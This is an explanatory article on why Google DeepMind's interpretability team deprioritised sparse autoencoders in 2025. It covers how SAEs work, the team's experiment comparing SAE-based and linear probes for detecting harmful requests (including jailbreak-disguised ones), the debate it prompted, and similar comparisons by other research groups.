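# Shifting AI safety research effort after disappointing results: the case of sparse autoencoders

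## What sparse autoencoders are and why so much effort went into them

In March 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it was "deprioritising" sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a method for breaking a language model's internal numbers down into parts that a person can read. The team would set most fundamental SAE research aside for the time being and keep SAEs as one tool among several. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who wrote the announcement, had found that a much simpler technique was better at spotting harmful requests, and other groups had reported similar disappointments. They also guessed that the field as a whole had over-invested in SAEs. Seven of the eight people who signed the announcement had co-written the team's large public release of SAEs the year before, so they were judging their own line of research.

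### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each token in a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for the token, called activations. Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model on which the DeepMind team did much of its work, has 42 layers. Anyone who runs the model can print the activations, but they have no labels, because training produced them and no engineer assigned their meanings. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from these internals. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a January 2025 review, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues list what they would like to do with the explanations: monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, edit their behaviour, and predict what they will do in situations nobody has tried.

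The natural place to start is the neuron, a single entry in the list. Some neurons track one recognisable thing, but this seems to be rare in large language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron is active tells a reader very little. Researchers call such a neuron "polysemantic".

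The usual explanation is superposition. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons if each concept gets a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons, instead of its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in networks small enough to understand fully. One of them compressed five input features of differing importance into two numbers. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

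Neighbouring corners of a pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbour's direction. Superposition creates these false signals, but a network can tolerate them when features are rare, because two features seldom occur together and the network can filter out false signals that are small. Longer lists of numbers can represent far more features, because although a space of n dimensions holds only n exactly perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

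Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without polysemantic neurons and gave up. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were still polysemantic. They explained why with a small calculation. Suppose a model has a single on/off neuron and sees four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model gets A right and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because it gives a lower loss. The remaining option was to untangle a model's activations after training.

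### How a sparse autoencoder works

If each activation list is a sum of a few concept directions from a very large set, then it should be possible to recover the set from enough examples. Mathematicians and neuroscientists knew this task as sparse dictionary learning long before language models, as a separate early study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), points out. An SAE does it approximately, with relatively little compute. It is a small network that sits beside the language model, takes in one activation list and is trained to reproduce it after passing it through a middle layer that is much wider than the input but must be almost all zeros.

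Write x for an activation list of n numbers. The SAE has M latents, with M much larger than n. Its encoder gives each latent i a strength f_i(x): it takes a weighted sum of the entries of x, adds a constant (the bias), and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU. Each latent also owns a direction d_i, a list of n numbers with total length one, and the M directions together are the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's strength and adds everything up, along with a constant b, to get the reconstruction x̂:

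$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small over billions of activation lists. This is the form that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give as the standard one:

$$L(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)$$

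The first term is the squared size of the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reproduce. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the total strength of the latents multiplied by a number λ that the researcher picks. The directions must keep length one, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions huge to compensate.

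A small example shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Let x = (3, 4), let the dictionary hold the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and set b = 0 and λ = 1. The first two latents, at strengths 3 and 4, rebuild x exactly with a penalty of 7. The third latent alone, at strength 5, also rebuilds x exactly, but with a penalty of 5, so using one latent gives a lower loss. Reducing its strength to 4.5 lowers the loss further. The reconstruction becomes (2.7, 3.6), which adds 0.25 in error but cuts the penalty by 0.5, for a total of 4.75. An encoder can compute these strengths in one step. If its weights equal the directions, the weighted sums are 3, 4 and 5. Biases of −4, −4 and −0.5 turn them into −1, 0 and 4.5, and ReLU then sets the −1 to 0, so only the third latent is active.

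SAE training doesn't specify what any latent should mean. People work that out afterwards by reading the texts on which a latent is most active, or by having another language model read them and write a label. One latent in the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers forced the latent to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text, which is some evidence that the model was using the latent's direction and that the SAE had found more than a pattern in the data. Researchers can also add a direction to the activations to change what the model writes, which is called steering.

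### Probes, baselines and out-of-distribution data

A linear probe is an older and much simpler way to find a direction. It is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights together define the direction. To build a probe, a researcher collects labelled texts, such as harmful and harmless requests, records the activations on each, and fits the weights that best separate the two groups. Sharkey and colleagues explain that with a probe, researchers start from a concept and look for the part of the network that matches it, while in reverse engineering, which includes SAEs, they split the network into parts and then ask what each part does. Researchers can therefore train an SAE without first choosing a concept and collecting labels, as a probe requires. This is much of the appeal of SAEs for anyone worried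 about dangers that nobody has thought of.

Probes can also mislead. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah, who leads much of this work at Anthropic, gives the example of an image classifier that has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes shortly before the layer where it detects dog heads. A probe for dog heads on the earlier layer will do very well by combining these detectors, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the layer already contains a dog-head detector. This is a serious fault for someone who wants to understand the network, but it hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the picture contains a dog.

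That second person cares about downstream tasks, which are tasks one can state without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. To justify its cost on such a task, a new method must beat a baseline, meaning a simpler or established method. For detection, the obvious baseline is the linear probe. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) observe in *Gemma Scope* that SAEs, unlike probes, can be very expensive and difficult to train.

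A fair comparison also requires specifying the test data. A probe learns from labels, so it would be unsurprising if it did better on new examples of the same kind as its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ in kind from the training data. They might be requests from another source, or requests disguised with a trick that the training set did not include. Performance on OOD data is closer to what safety requires, since people who want to misuse a model will keep inventing new disguises. A method that had found the model's real concepts should also have an advantage on such data over one that had merely fitted its training examples.

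### A strong hope and a weak one

The ambitious hope was that an SAE's latents would be a complete list of the concepts a model uses. In May 2023, Olah explained why this would matter for safety. People would like to claim that a model will never lie or never manipulate its users. Ordinary testing cannot support such a claim, because tests measure average behaviour on the inputs somebody tried, and the worry is about the worst case on inputs nobody tried. With a complete set of features, one could in principle check each one and so learn something about all of the model's behaviour at once. Olah called this a "north star", but also vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of not working. It needed a way to scale the analysis up to large models and a solution to superposition, for which SAEs were a candidate.

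The strong hope also assumes that there is a list to find. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but they were somewhat encouraged to find very similar latents in two models trained from different random starting points. By March 2025, Smith and colleagues doubted that a canonical set of true concepts exists, and thought current SAEs were clearly far from capturing one.

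The weak hope is that a decent but imperfect decomposition might still help a researcher see why a model fails in some odd way, what it accidentally learned from a dataset, or whether it shows signs of deception.

The two hopes justify very different amounts of effort. If SAEs had a fair chance of delivering the complete list, a large effort made sense even with no practical results for years, because no other available method could do the same job. If SAEs are a tool for noticing things, they have to compete with probes, with reading the model's outputs and with whatever else a researcher could do in the same week. Smith and colleagues made a similar argument, writing that the community's large investment was most justified by the hope that SAEs would transform everything else in interpretability.

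### The investment of 2023 and 2024

Early results gave researchers reason to put more work into SAEs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, about the smallest language model they could not already reverse-engineer. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents, and examined one dictionary of 4,096 in detail. They argued that the typical latent was interpretable and that latents were far easier to interpret than neurons. It was unclear whether any of these results would hold in a model that people actually use.

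Scaling SAEs had been "a major priority" for Anthropic's interpretability team. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) reported on three SAEs trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model then in service. They had roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves some 12 million in use. The SAEs had latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, which also responded to pictures of it, and for security holes in computer code, deception, flattery and power-seeking.

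Some of the latents looked like steps in a chain of reasoning. The researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off each active latent in turn to see which mattered for the answer "Sacramento". The five with the largest effect stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, although the sentence mentions neither California nor the Lakers. The researchers admitted that the example was somewhat cherry-picked and that other prompts had given less tidy results. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also concedes that the safety benefits of this line of work had so far been "aspirational". Still, for anyone who held the strong hope, these results were about as good a sign as they could have asked for in 2024.

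Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had also committed to SAEs. In an April 2024 progress update, they named scaling SAEs to larger models and doing further basic science on SAEs as their two main goals. Some of that science concerned the loss. Its penalty makes SAEs systematically underestimate how strongly their latents are present, as in the numerical example above, where it lowered the latent's strength from 5 to 4.5. The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues uses one set of weights to determine which latents are active and another to estimate how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the first. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, it needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. The team's next design, the JumpReLU SAE, gives each latent a threshold, sets anything below it to zero and leaves anything above it unchanged. Its penalty counts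 the active latents regardless of their strength. With a threshold of 4.5 in the example, the sums 3 and 4 would become zero, the 5 would stay at 5, and the reconstruction would be exact.

Gemma Scope, which Smith and most of the other signatories of March 2025 had worked on, came next. Academic groups could not afford to train SAEs across a whole modern model, so the team trained them and released them for free. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs, with more than 30 million latents in total, covering every layer and sublayer of two Gemma 2 models and selected layers of a third. The release contains over 2,000 SAEs if versions at different levels of sparsity are counted separately. Training took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes (some 22 million gigabytes) of activations to disk.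 Activations for 8 billion tokens from one point in one layer of Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes, and the team recorded three points in each of 42 layers.

### Why progress meant reconstruction against sparsity

With spending on this scale, researchers needed a way to tell better SAEs from worse ones. The direct test would be to compare the latents with a list of the model's true concepts, but nobody has such a list; SAEs were supposed to provide one. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to guide them and reported that they had found nothing satisfactory. Instead, they relied on reading latents by hand, tracking how often latents were active, checking the reconstruction, and running trials on toy models where they knew the right answer.

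Researchers settled mainly on two numbers for evaluating SAEs. L0 is the average number of latents active at a time. "Loss recovered" measures fidelity: researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text, on a scale where 1 means no worse. More active latents allow a better reconstruction, so researchers train a series of SAEs at different values of λ and plot one number against the other. A new design counts as progress if its curve shows better fidelity at every level of sparsity.

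This measure takes little computation, needs no human judgment, and lets anyone compare two designs. Templeton and colleagues also found that the training loss, which combines the same two concerns, fell predictably as they added computing power, so they could plan large runs in advance. They said the loss was only a proxy for their goal of finding interpretable features that explain what the model does.

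A good score on the proxy does not guarantee a useful dictionary. Suppose that in the small example the model really held two separate concepts, one along (1, 0) at strength 3 and one along (0, 1) at strength 4. The single latent along (0.6, 0.8) would still score better on that input, because it reproduces the activations just as well with one active latent as the true pair does with two. But a researcher who needed to know about the first concept alone could not read it off that latent. High average fidelity also doesn't help if the small part that the SAE fails to reproduce contains the information somebody needs.

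The people building SAEs knew this. Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that an SAE can score well on both numbers and still fail at interpretability tasks, and that there was no consensus on how to assess usefulness downstream. As a partial check, they had raters score 342 latents from 0 (not interpretable) to 2 (interpretable), in most cases without knowing which design each came from. Gated SAEs scored 0.13 points higher, too little to rule out chance. So as far as these raters could tell, the new design was about as interpretable as the old one, even though it was clearly better on the standard curve. When Gemma Scope appeared later that year, Lieberum and colleagues still reported that nobody agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, and they listed how to apply SAEs to real-world tasks as an open problem.

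## The team's own controlled test: detecting harmful requests

Since researchers had no agreed way to tell whether an SAE was useful, the DeepMind team designed its own test. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with hard problems, such as working out whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, they should already let people do something new. The team wanted an objectively scored downstream task that other people cared about and on which SAEs might have an advantage, so it chose detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat model. It planned to test the detectors on disguises absent from their training data. The team would have taken an SAE-based detector that scored close to the baseline, but worked in a different way, as a sign that SAEs deserved further work.

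Detectors in this experiment had to identify a user's harmful intent, whether or not the model refused the request. A jailbreak is a wording that gets a chat model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Harmful requests kept the label "harmful" even when a jailbreak worked.

### The prediction

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn from its training data. Noise is a quirk of the particular training examples and doesn't help even on new examples of the same kind. A spurious correlation holds throughout one kind of data but fails elsewhere, as when all the harmful examples come from a source with unusual punctuation. True signal holds everywhere. Noise is easy to avoid with a few thousand examples, so performance on OOD data depends mostly on whether the probe has learned true signal or spurious correlations.

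The team expected SAEs to help with this. An ordinary linear probe is "dense", meaning that it puts a weight on each of the thousands of numbers in an activation list, so it can pick up a faint spurious cue by adding up many small contributions. A sparse probe reads only a few SAE latents. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity, and phrasing typical of people trying to trick a model. They also assumed that the SAE had a latent or a small cluster of latents for each of these. If so, a probe limited to a few latents would have to use the important concepts and leave out minor cues. The team therefore expected the dense probe to do at least as well on familiar data and the sparse SAE probe to do better OOD.

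### The data and the probes

The team used Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training set took its harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and its harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. The OOD set combined AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests; a benchmark of toxic-sounding requests that models often refuse by mistake; and an internal DeepMind set of chat data.

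Smith and colleagues then made both sets harder by adding jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests, so that these prompts didn't look harmful. The training data included four jailbreaks. Most were role-play framings, and one was a string of characters that a computer search had found to weaken refusals. Two other jailbreaks appeared only in the OOD set. Where jailbreaks differed in strength, the team put the weaker ones in the training data so that the OOD set would be a harder test.

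The team also made harmless prompts that look harmful by keeping the text of a harmful request but changing what the user wanted done with it. In the training data, some prompts asked only for the number of words in the text, and others put the request in a numbered list and told the model to skip that number. The OOD set used different tricks, such as asking for the text in capital letters. A detector that reacted only to alarming words would flag all of these prompts. After these additions, the team had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind and 3,850 OOD examples.

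Each token has its own list of activations, but a detector needs one score per prompt. The team compared taking the highest value across the prompt with reading only the values at the marker that ends the user's turn. Taking the highest value generally worked slightly better. The researchers guessed that the difference was small because the model already collects information about a harmful request at that marker. They placed the probes at layer 20 of 42, where they had found the most reliable performance.

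The team compared four kinds of probe. The baseline was a dense linear probe on the raw activations. The second used the strength of a single SAE latent as its score. The third combined between 2 and 50 latents. The team chose these either by how much their average strength differed between harmful and harmless examples or by a regression with a penalty that drives most weights to zero, and both methods gave similar results. The fourth was a dense linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. The team included it to test whether the SAE had preserved the information the task requires. Nobody would use it in practice, since it takes more compute than an ordinary probe and has no extra information to use.

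### How AUROC works

The team scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A probe gives each prompt a number, and whoever deploys it picks a threshold above which a prompt counts as harmful. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful prompts but also raises more false alarms. The curve plots the share of harmful prompts caught against the share of harmless prompts flagged at every possible threshold.

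The AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6). The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every harmful prompt above every harmless one gives 1.

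AUROC therefore measures whether a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, and a probe can do this perfectly while its threshold is useless. If every harmful prompt in a new dataset scores between 0.3 and 0.4 and every harmless one scores below 0.2, the AUROC is 1, yet a threshold of 0.5 carried over from the training data misses every harmful prompt. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which appeared well after the DeepMind decision, reports a similar problem in practice. Probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC when researchers moved them from a base model to models derived from it, but a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

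### What the probes scored

The dense linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the OOD data. This result and the SAEs' failure to match it surprised Smith and colleagues, because detecting harmful intent had seemed complicated. They concluded that developers could already use linear probes as monitors for unsafe behaviour that take little compute.

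Probes on single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Probes on several latents were nearly perfect on in-distribution data, where they matched the dense probe, but did distinctly worse than it out of distribution (OOD). The team had expected the sparse probes to outperform the dense probe OOD but not in distribution.

The announcement isn't quite consistent about the size of these gaps. According to its summary, a probe needs roughly 20 latents to fit the training data, but according to its results section, five or more leave only a small gap to the dense probe. The results section also reports that the best single latent, from an improved SAE, came close to the dense probe on OOD data in some cases. So the sparse probes reliably did worse than the dense probe, but the margin depended on the SAE and the number of latents.

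The team improved the SAEs to make the comparison fair. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model had been trained on that model's activations on ordinary text formatted to look like user prompts, not on its actual conversations. After the first disappointing results, the team suspected that the SAEs lacked latents for things that occur only in chat. It trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones by continuing their training on that data. Both methods helped about equally, and the team estimated that fine-tuning closed about half of the gap to the dense probe.

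Further changes made no clear difference. The team reset some of the latents before fine-tuning, in case all of them already represented other concepts, and added the probe's training prompts to the SAE's data. Smith and colleagues found it curious that so little mattered and acknowledged that their setup might be too noisy to show small improvements. That possibility weakens any claim that no SAE could have done better, but the lack of clear improvement after these changes makes poor preparation a less likely explanation for the result.

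The probe on the reconstructions gave the most direct evidence about the SAEs themselves. Smith and colleagues report how much worse it did than the same kind of probe on the raw activations, and since they measured the other probes by AUROC, these are presumably differences in AUROC too:

| Loss from probing the reconstruction | Training data | Held-out data of the same kind | OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
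| Original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Reconstruction error hardly affected the probe on familiar data, so a researcher who tested only on that data would have concluded that the SAE kept everything important. On out-of-distribution (OOD) data, the original SAE lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.048, from 0.999 to about 0.951. The probe on the raw activations misranked about one in a thousand pairs of harmful and harmless requests, while the probe on the reconstructions misranked about one in twenty. Fine-tuning recovered less than a fifth of the lost AUROC.

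Testing at a single layer may have put the sparse probes at a disadvantage. A reader raised this objection to a similar study, in the comments on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* (2025), a post by the study's lead authors, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels. A model might represent a concept with a few latents at one layer and only as a blend of many at another. At the wrong layer, a dense probe can still combine many weakly related cues, while a probe limited to a few latents can't. The person who replied agreed in principle but doubted that it would change much. The same objection applies to DeepMind's choice of layer 20. Letting each method use its best layer would answer it.

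### The question-mark latent

The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data, though it hadn't set out to test them for this. In an early version of the experiment, Smith and colleagues looked at which latents best separated the HarmBench requests from the Alpaca ones, and one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that only Alpaca contained questions, because all the harmful examples were instructions. A probe could therefore do well in training by treating a question mark as a sign that a request was harmless. The datasets also differed in other ways unrelated to harm, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The team evened out the formatting before running the experiment reported above.

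If the team had used only linear probes, it might never have noticed the question marks without reading the data. Because the flaw is in the dataset, the SAE doesn't have to be trained on the model that the researchers want to monitor. An SAE for a small open model could expose the flaw before anyone trains a probe on a larger model.

The cleaning also helped the dense probe, which would presumably have learned to rely on the question marks and generalised less well if the team had left them in. Smith and colleagues say that this slightly biases the comparison against SAEs. But the sparse probes gained from the cleaning too, since the question-mark latent was among those they would have picked, and only a second run on the uncleaned data could show which gained more. The experiment compares an SAE probe with a dense probe on data that SAEs had already helped to clean. Someone who already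 has an SAE might care more about whether it helps them build a better dense probe, and the team's experience suggests that it would.

This advantage may not be unique to SAEs. Smith and colleagues cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, February 2025), which found similar flaws in datasets without using an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a linear probe over a large body of ordinary text and read the passages on which it scored highest. The DeepMind team thought the same method would probably have worked on its own data.

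Work published after the decision shows how much a probe's success can depend on such cleaning. In *False Sense of Security* (September 2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of seven chat models, using Alpaca as the harmless data and one of two collections of prompts as the harmful data. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples of the same kind. But they caught only between 0% and about 31% of HarmBench requests, which they had not seen, and between 0.4% and about 43% of AdvBench requests.

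Wang and colleagues traced much of this to phrasing. They replaced the dangerous part of harmful prompts but kept the sentence structure, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The classifiers still labeled most of the new prompts harmful. When the researchers reworded these harmless prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

The training data are a likelier cause of the difference from DeepMind's 0.999 than the measure. Wang and colleagues counted correct decisions at a fixed threshold, whereas AUROC ignores thresholds, but this can't fully explain the difference. One of their classifiers, on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, flagged none of the HarmBench requests and about 10% of the harmless prompts from another dataset. A tenth of the harmless prompts therefore scored higher than every harmful one, so its AUROC on those two sets was at most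 0.90. DeepMind's training data contained disguised harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, and the team had evened out the formatting. Its result shows that a linear probe can generalise almost perfectly from carefully built data, but not that a probe trained on whatever data are available will do so.

### Why the sparse probes might have failed

Smith and colleagues offer four possible explanations, and these have different implications for SAEs.

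One possible explanation is that harmful intent is not a simple function of a few basic concepts. In that case, a sparse probe would perform poorly even on an SAE whose latents matched the model's own concepts exactly. The team was divided about whether this would be a fundamental problem with SAEs. It could be, because people need to detect things like harmful intent, and a method that doesn't isolate them isn't much use for that. Or the problem could be the concept itself, which is fuzzy and depends on what the people labelling the data consider harmful. But if the labels were so arbitrary, it would be surprising for a linear probe to work as well as it did on new datasets.

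Alternatively, harmful intent might be simple, but the SAE might have learned the relevant concepts badly. A latent that mostly tracks violence but doesn't activate on some violent requests would cause errors in any probe that relied on it. Some of the relevant directions might also have been missing from the dictionary, so that the probe had to approximate them with other latents. The losses in the table above fit both explanations, since they show that the SAE's errors affected information the task needed.

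The remaining explanation is that an SAE has latents for spurious cues as well as for real ones. The question-mark latent was easy to interpret and accurately described the text, but it would have been a terrible detector of harm. If a latent for violence and a latent for punctuation both fit the training labels, nothing about a sparse probe favors the one for violence. A researcher could fix this by removing the suspicious latents by hand, although the team had in effect already done so when it cleaned the data.

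The team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. Each has different implications for where to put effort. If SAEs learn concepts badly or miss some of them, the result counts against the SAEs of early 2025, but it could equally be a reason to improve them. If people need concepts that even an ideal SAE would not isolate, better training won't help, and the case for moving away from SAEs is stronger. If spurious latents are to blame, the fault lies almost entirely with choosing latents automatically. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, and Smith and colleagues admit that telling fixable flaws from fundamental ones is extremely hard.

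### Would a perfect SAE have passed?

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, wrote on X that people originally hoped SAEs would find things nobody was looking for, represent concepts crisply, and break activations down completely. He thought the probing experiment tested crispness and completeness, because a crisp and complete decomposition should have done better. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment did not test what its designers thought it did.

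Marks disagreed. He expected that sparse probes on an SAE's latents might generalise no better than dense probes, even if the SAE split a model's activations perfectly and completely into concepts that people can understand. He thought the experiment tested a different claim, that a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. That claim isn't about SAEs or even about neural networks, and he thought the arguments for it had been fairly weak from the start.

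A small calculation shows how he could be right. Suppose a perfect SAE gives a researcher 101 latents, each of which points to the correct answer 60% of the time on OOD data, independently of the others. A probe that takes a majority vote of five of them is right about 68% of the time, while one that uses all 101 is right about 98% of the time. The sparse probe does much worse because it ignores most of the evidence, even though the SAE has no flaws. Real latents are not independent, so the gap would be smaller in practice.

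An unnamed reader of Smith and colleagues' announcement reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. The reader argued that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept once researchers have defined it well and have clean labels for it. An SAE latent might instead capture the model's own slightly different version of the concept, one that matches the researchers' version 98% of the time. A probe built on that latent would score worse on the benchmark, but the latent would better predict what the model will do. The reader suggested that predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, would be a fairer test.

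Yeo, Prakash and colleagues ran a similar test in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* in May 2025, two months after the decision. They used a smaller Gemma 2 model with its Gemma Scope SAEs, and Llama 3.1 8B. They found a handful of latents that influence whether the model refuses, then trained one probe on those latents and a dense probe on the raw activations. They trained both probes on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests, and tested them partly on disguised harmful requests that had got past the model's refusals. The sparse probe scored 0.86 on Gemma and 0.75 on Llama, compared with 0.68 and 0.51 for the dense probe.

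These scores don't overturn DeepMind's result, because the two tests seem to have counted different answers as correct. Yeo and colleagues write that a good probe should detect a successful jailbreak as harmless, so they appear to have scored probes on whether the model would refuse. The dense probe on Llama got only 3% of the disguised requests right, but the same answers would be 97% right by DeepMind's standard, which counts a disguised harmful request as harmful. The comparison also favours the latents, because the researchers had picked them for their effect on refusal, while nothing in the dense probe's training data distinguished refusal from harm. Still, the result lends some support to the view that SAE latents do better when the target is something the model itself does.

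Nanda replied to Marks partly by saying that the probing experiment was only one of several reasons for the decision. But he also defended it as evidence. He argued that if SAEs are to be judged by their usefulness, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a score slightly below the dense probe's. A large gap suggested to him that the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAE was poor. He added that his own team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved.

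Marks accepted that some of Nanda's other reasons did count against SAEs, but he thought that when a linear probe beats an SAE, researchers should usually think less of interpretability as a whole. He considered a linear probe ordinary machine learning if it is used only as a classifier and nobody examines its direction, and he thought a problem that such a probe solves didn't need interpretability. If he is right, the experiment is a poor argument for moving people from SAEs to another interpretability method, unless that method is aimed at problems that probes can't solve. For a fair test of SAEs, he would have a person read the latents and decide which ones the classifier may use.

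How much the failed prediction should count against SAEs depends on how likely it was to come true if SAEs work well. Suppose someone saw a 50% chance that SAEs find a model's real concepts, and expected the sparse probe to win 80% of the time if they do and 20% of the time if they don't. The probe's defeat should lower that 50% to 20%. If Marks is right, and the probe would have won only 30% of the time even with a good SAE, the defeat lowers it only to 47%. Smith and colleagues moved partly towards Marks's view, writing that in hindsight they were much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution.

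Marks's argument doesn't apply to the probe trained on the reconstructions, though. That probe was dense, so it had access to all the cues, and an SAE that missed nothing would not have lowered its performance. The loss of 0.048 is therefore evidence that these particular SAEs are incomplete, on a task that matters for safety. The drop doesn't prove that the information was lost, because errors in the reconstruction could also have led the probe to learn a worse direction. In both cases the cause is reconstruction error, which researchers already knew about. The new finding was that this error can hurt performance on unfamiliar data even when it is nearly harmless on familiar data.

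The result clearly favours a linear probe when a developer has good labels for harmful requests. It is much weaker evidence about cases where there are no labels because nobody has thought of the danger yet, since the team supplied the concept and the labels from the outset. Nanda still considered SAEs promising for finding the unexpected. The team called its probing results disheartening but did not think they justified a change of course on their own. It also relied on parallel work by other groups, which had tried SAEs on probing, unlearning and steering with similarly poor results.

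## Controlled comparisons by other groups: probing, steering and unlearning

In February 2025, a month before DeepMind's announcement, Kantamneni and colleagues published the largest of the parallel projects. They compared SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, whereas the DeepMind team used one. The tasks included determining whether a named athlete plays basketball, whether a headline ran on a front page, and whether one sentence follows from another. The main experiments, like DeepMind's, used Gemma 2 9B and its Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20.

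### Probing under difficult conditions

The researchers read the activations at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they chose latents by the difference in average strength, one of DeepMind's two methods, and kept the top 16 or 128. The baselines were a linear classifier on the raw activations (logistic regression) and four other standard methods, including nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

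Their main test, which they call the "quiver of arrows", imitates a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the best. They picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data, then repeated this with SAE probes added to the options. The change in test AUROC measures the benefit of adding SAE probes, and it can be negative. If logistic regression scores 0.90 on both sets, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 on the validation data but 0.88 on the test data, the practitioner switches to the SAE probe and test AUROC falls by 0.02.

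With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit, because a better set of concepts can add little when the labels are good. They expected SAEs to help when the data were poor, and tested four kinds of poor data. In two of these, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

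| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Logistic regression better on average |
| Covariate shift (OOD test data) | Eight test sets with, for example, translated text or altered names | Logistic regression generally better |

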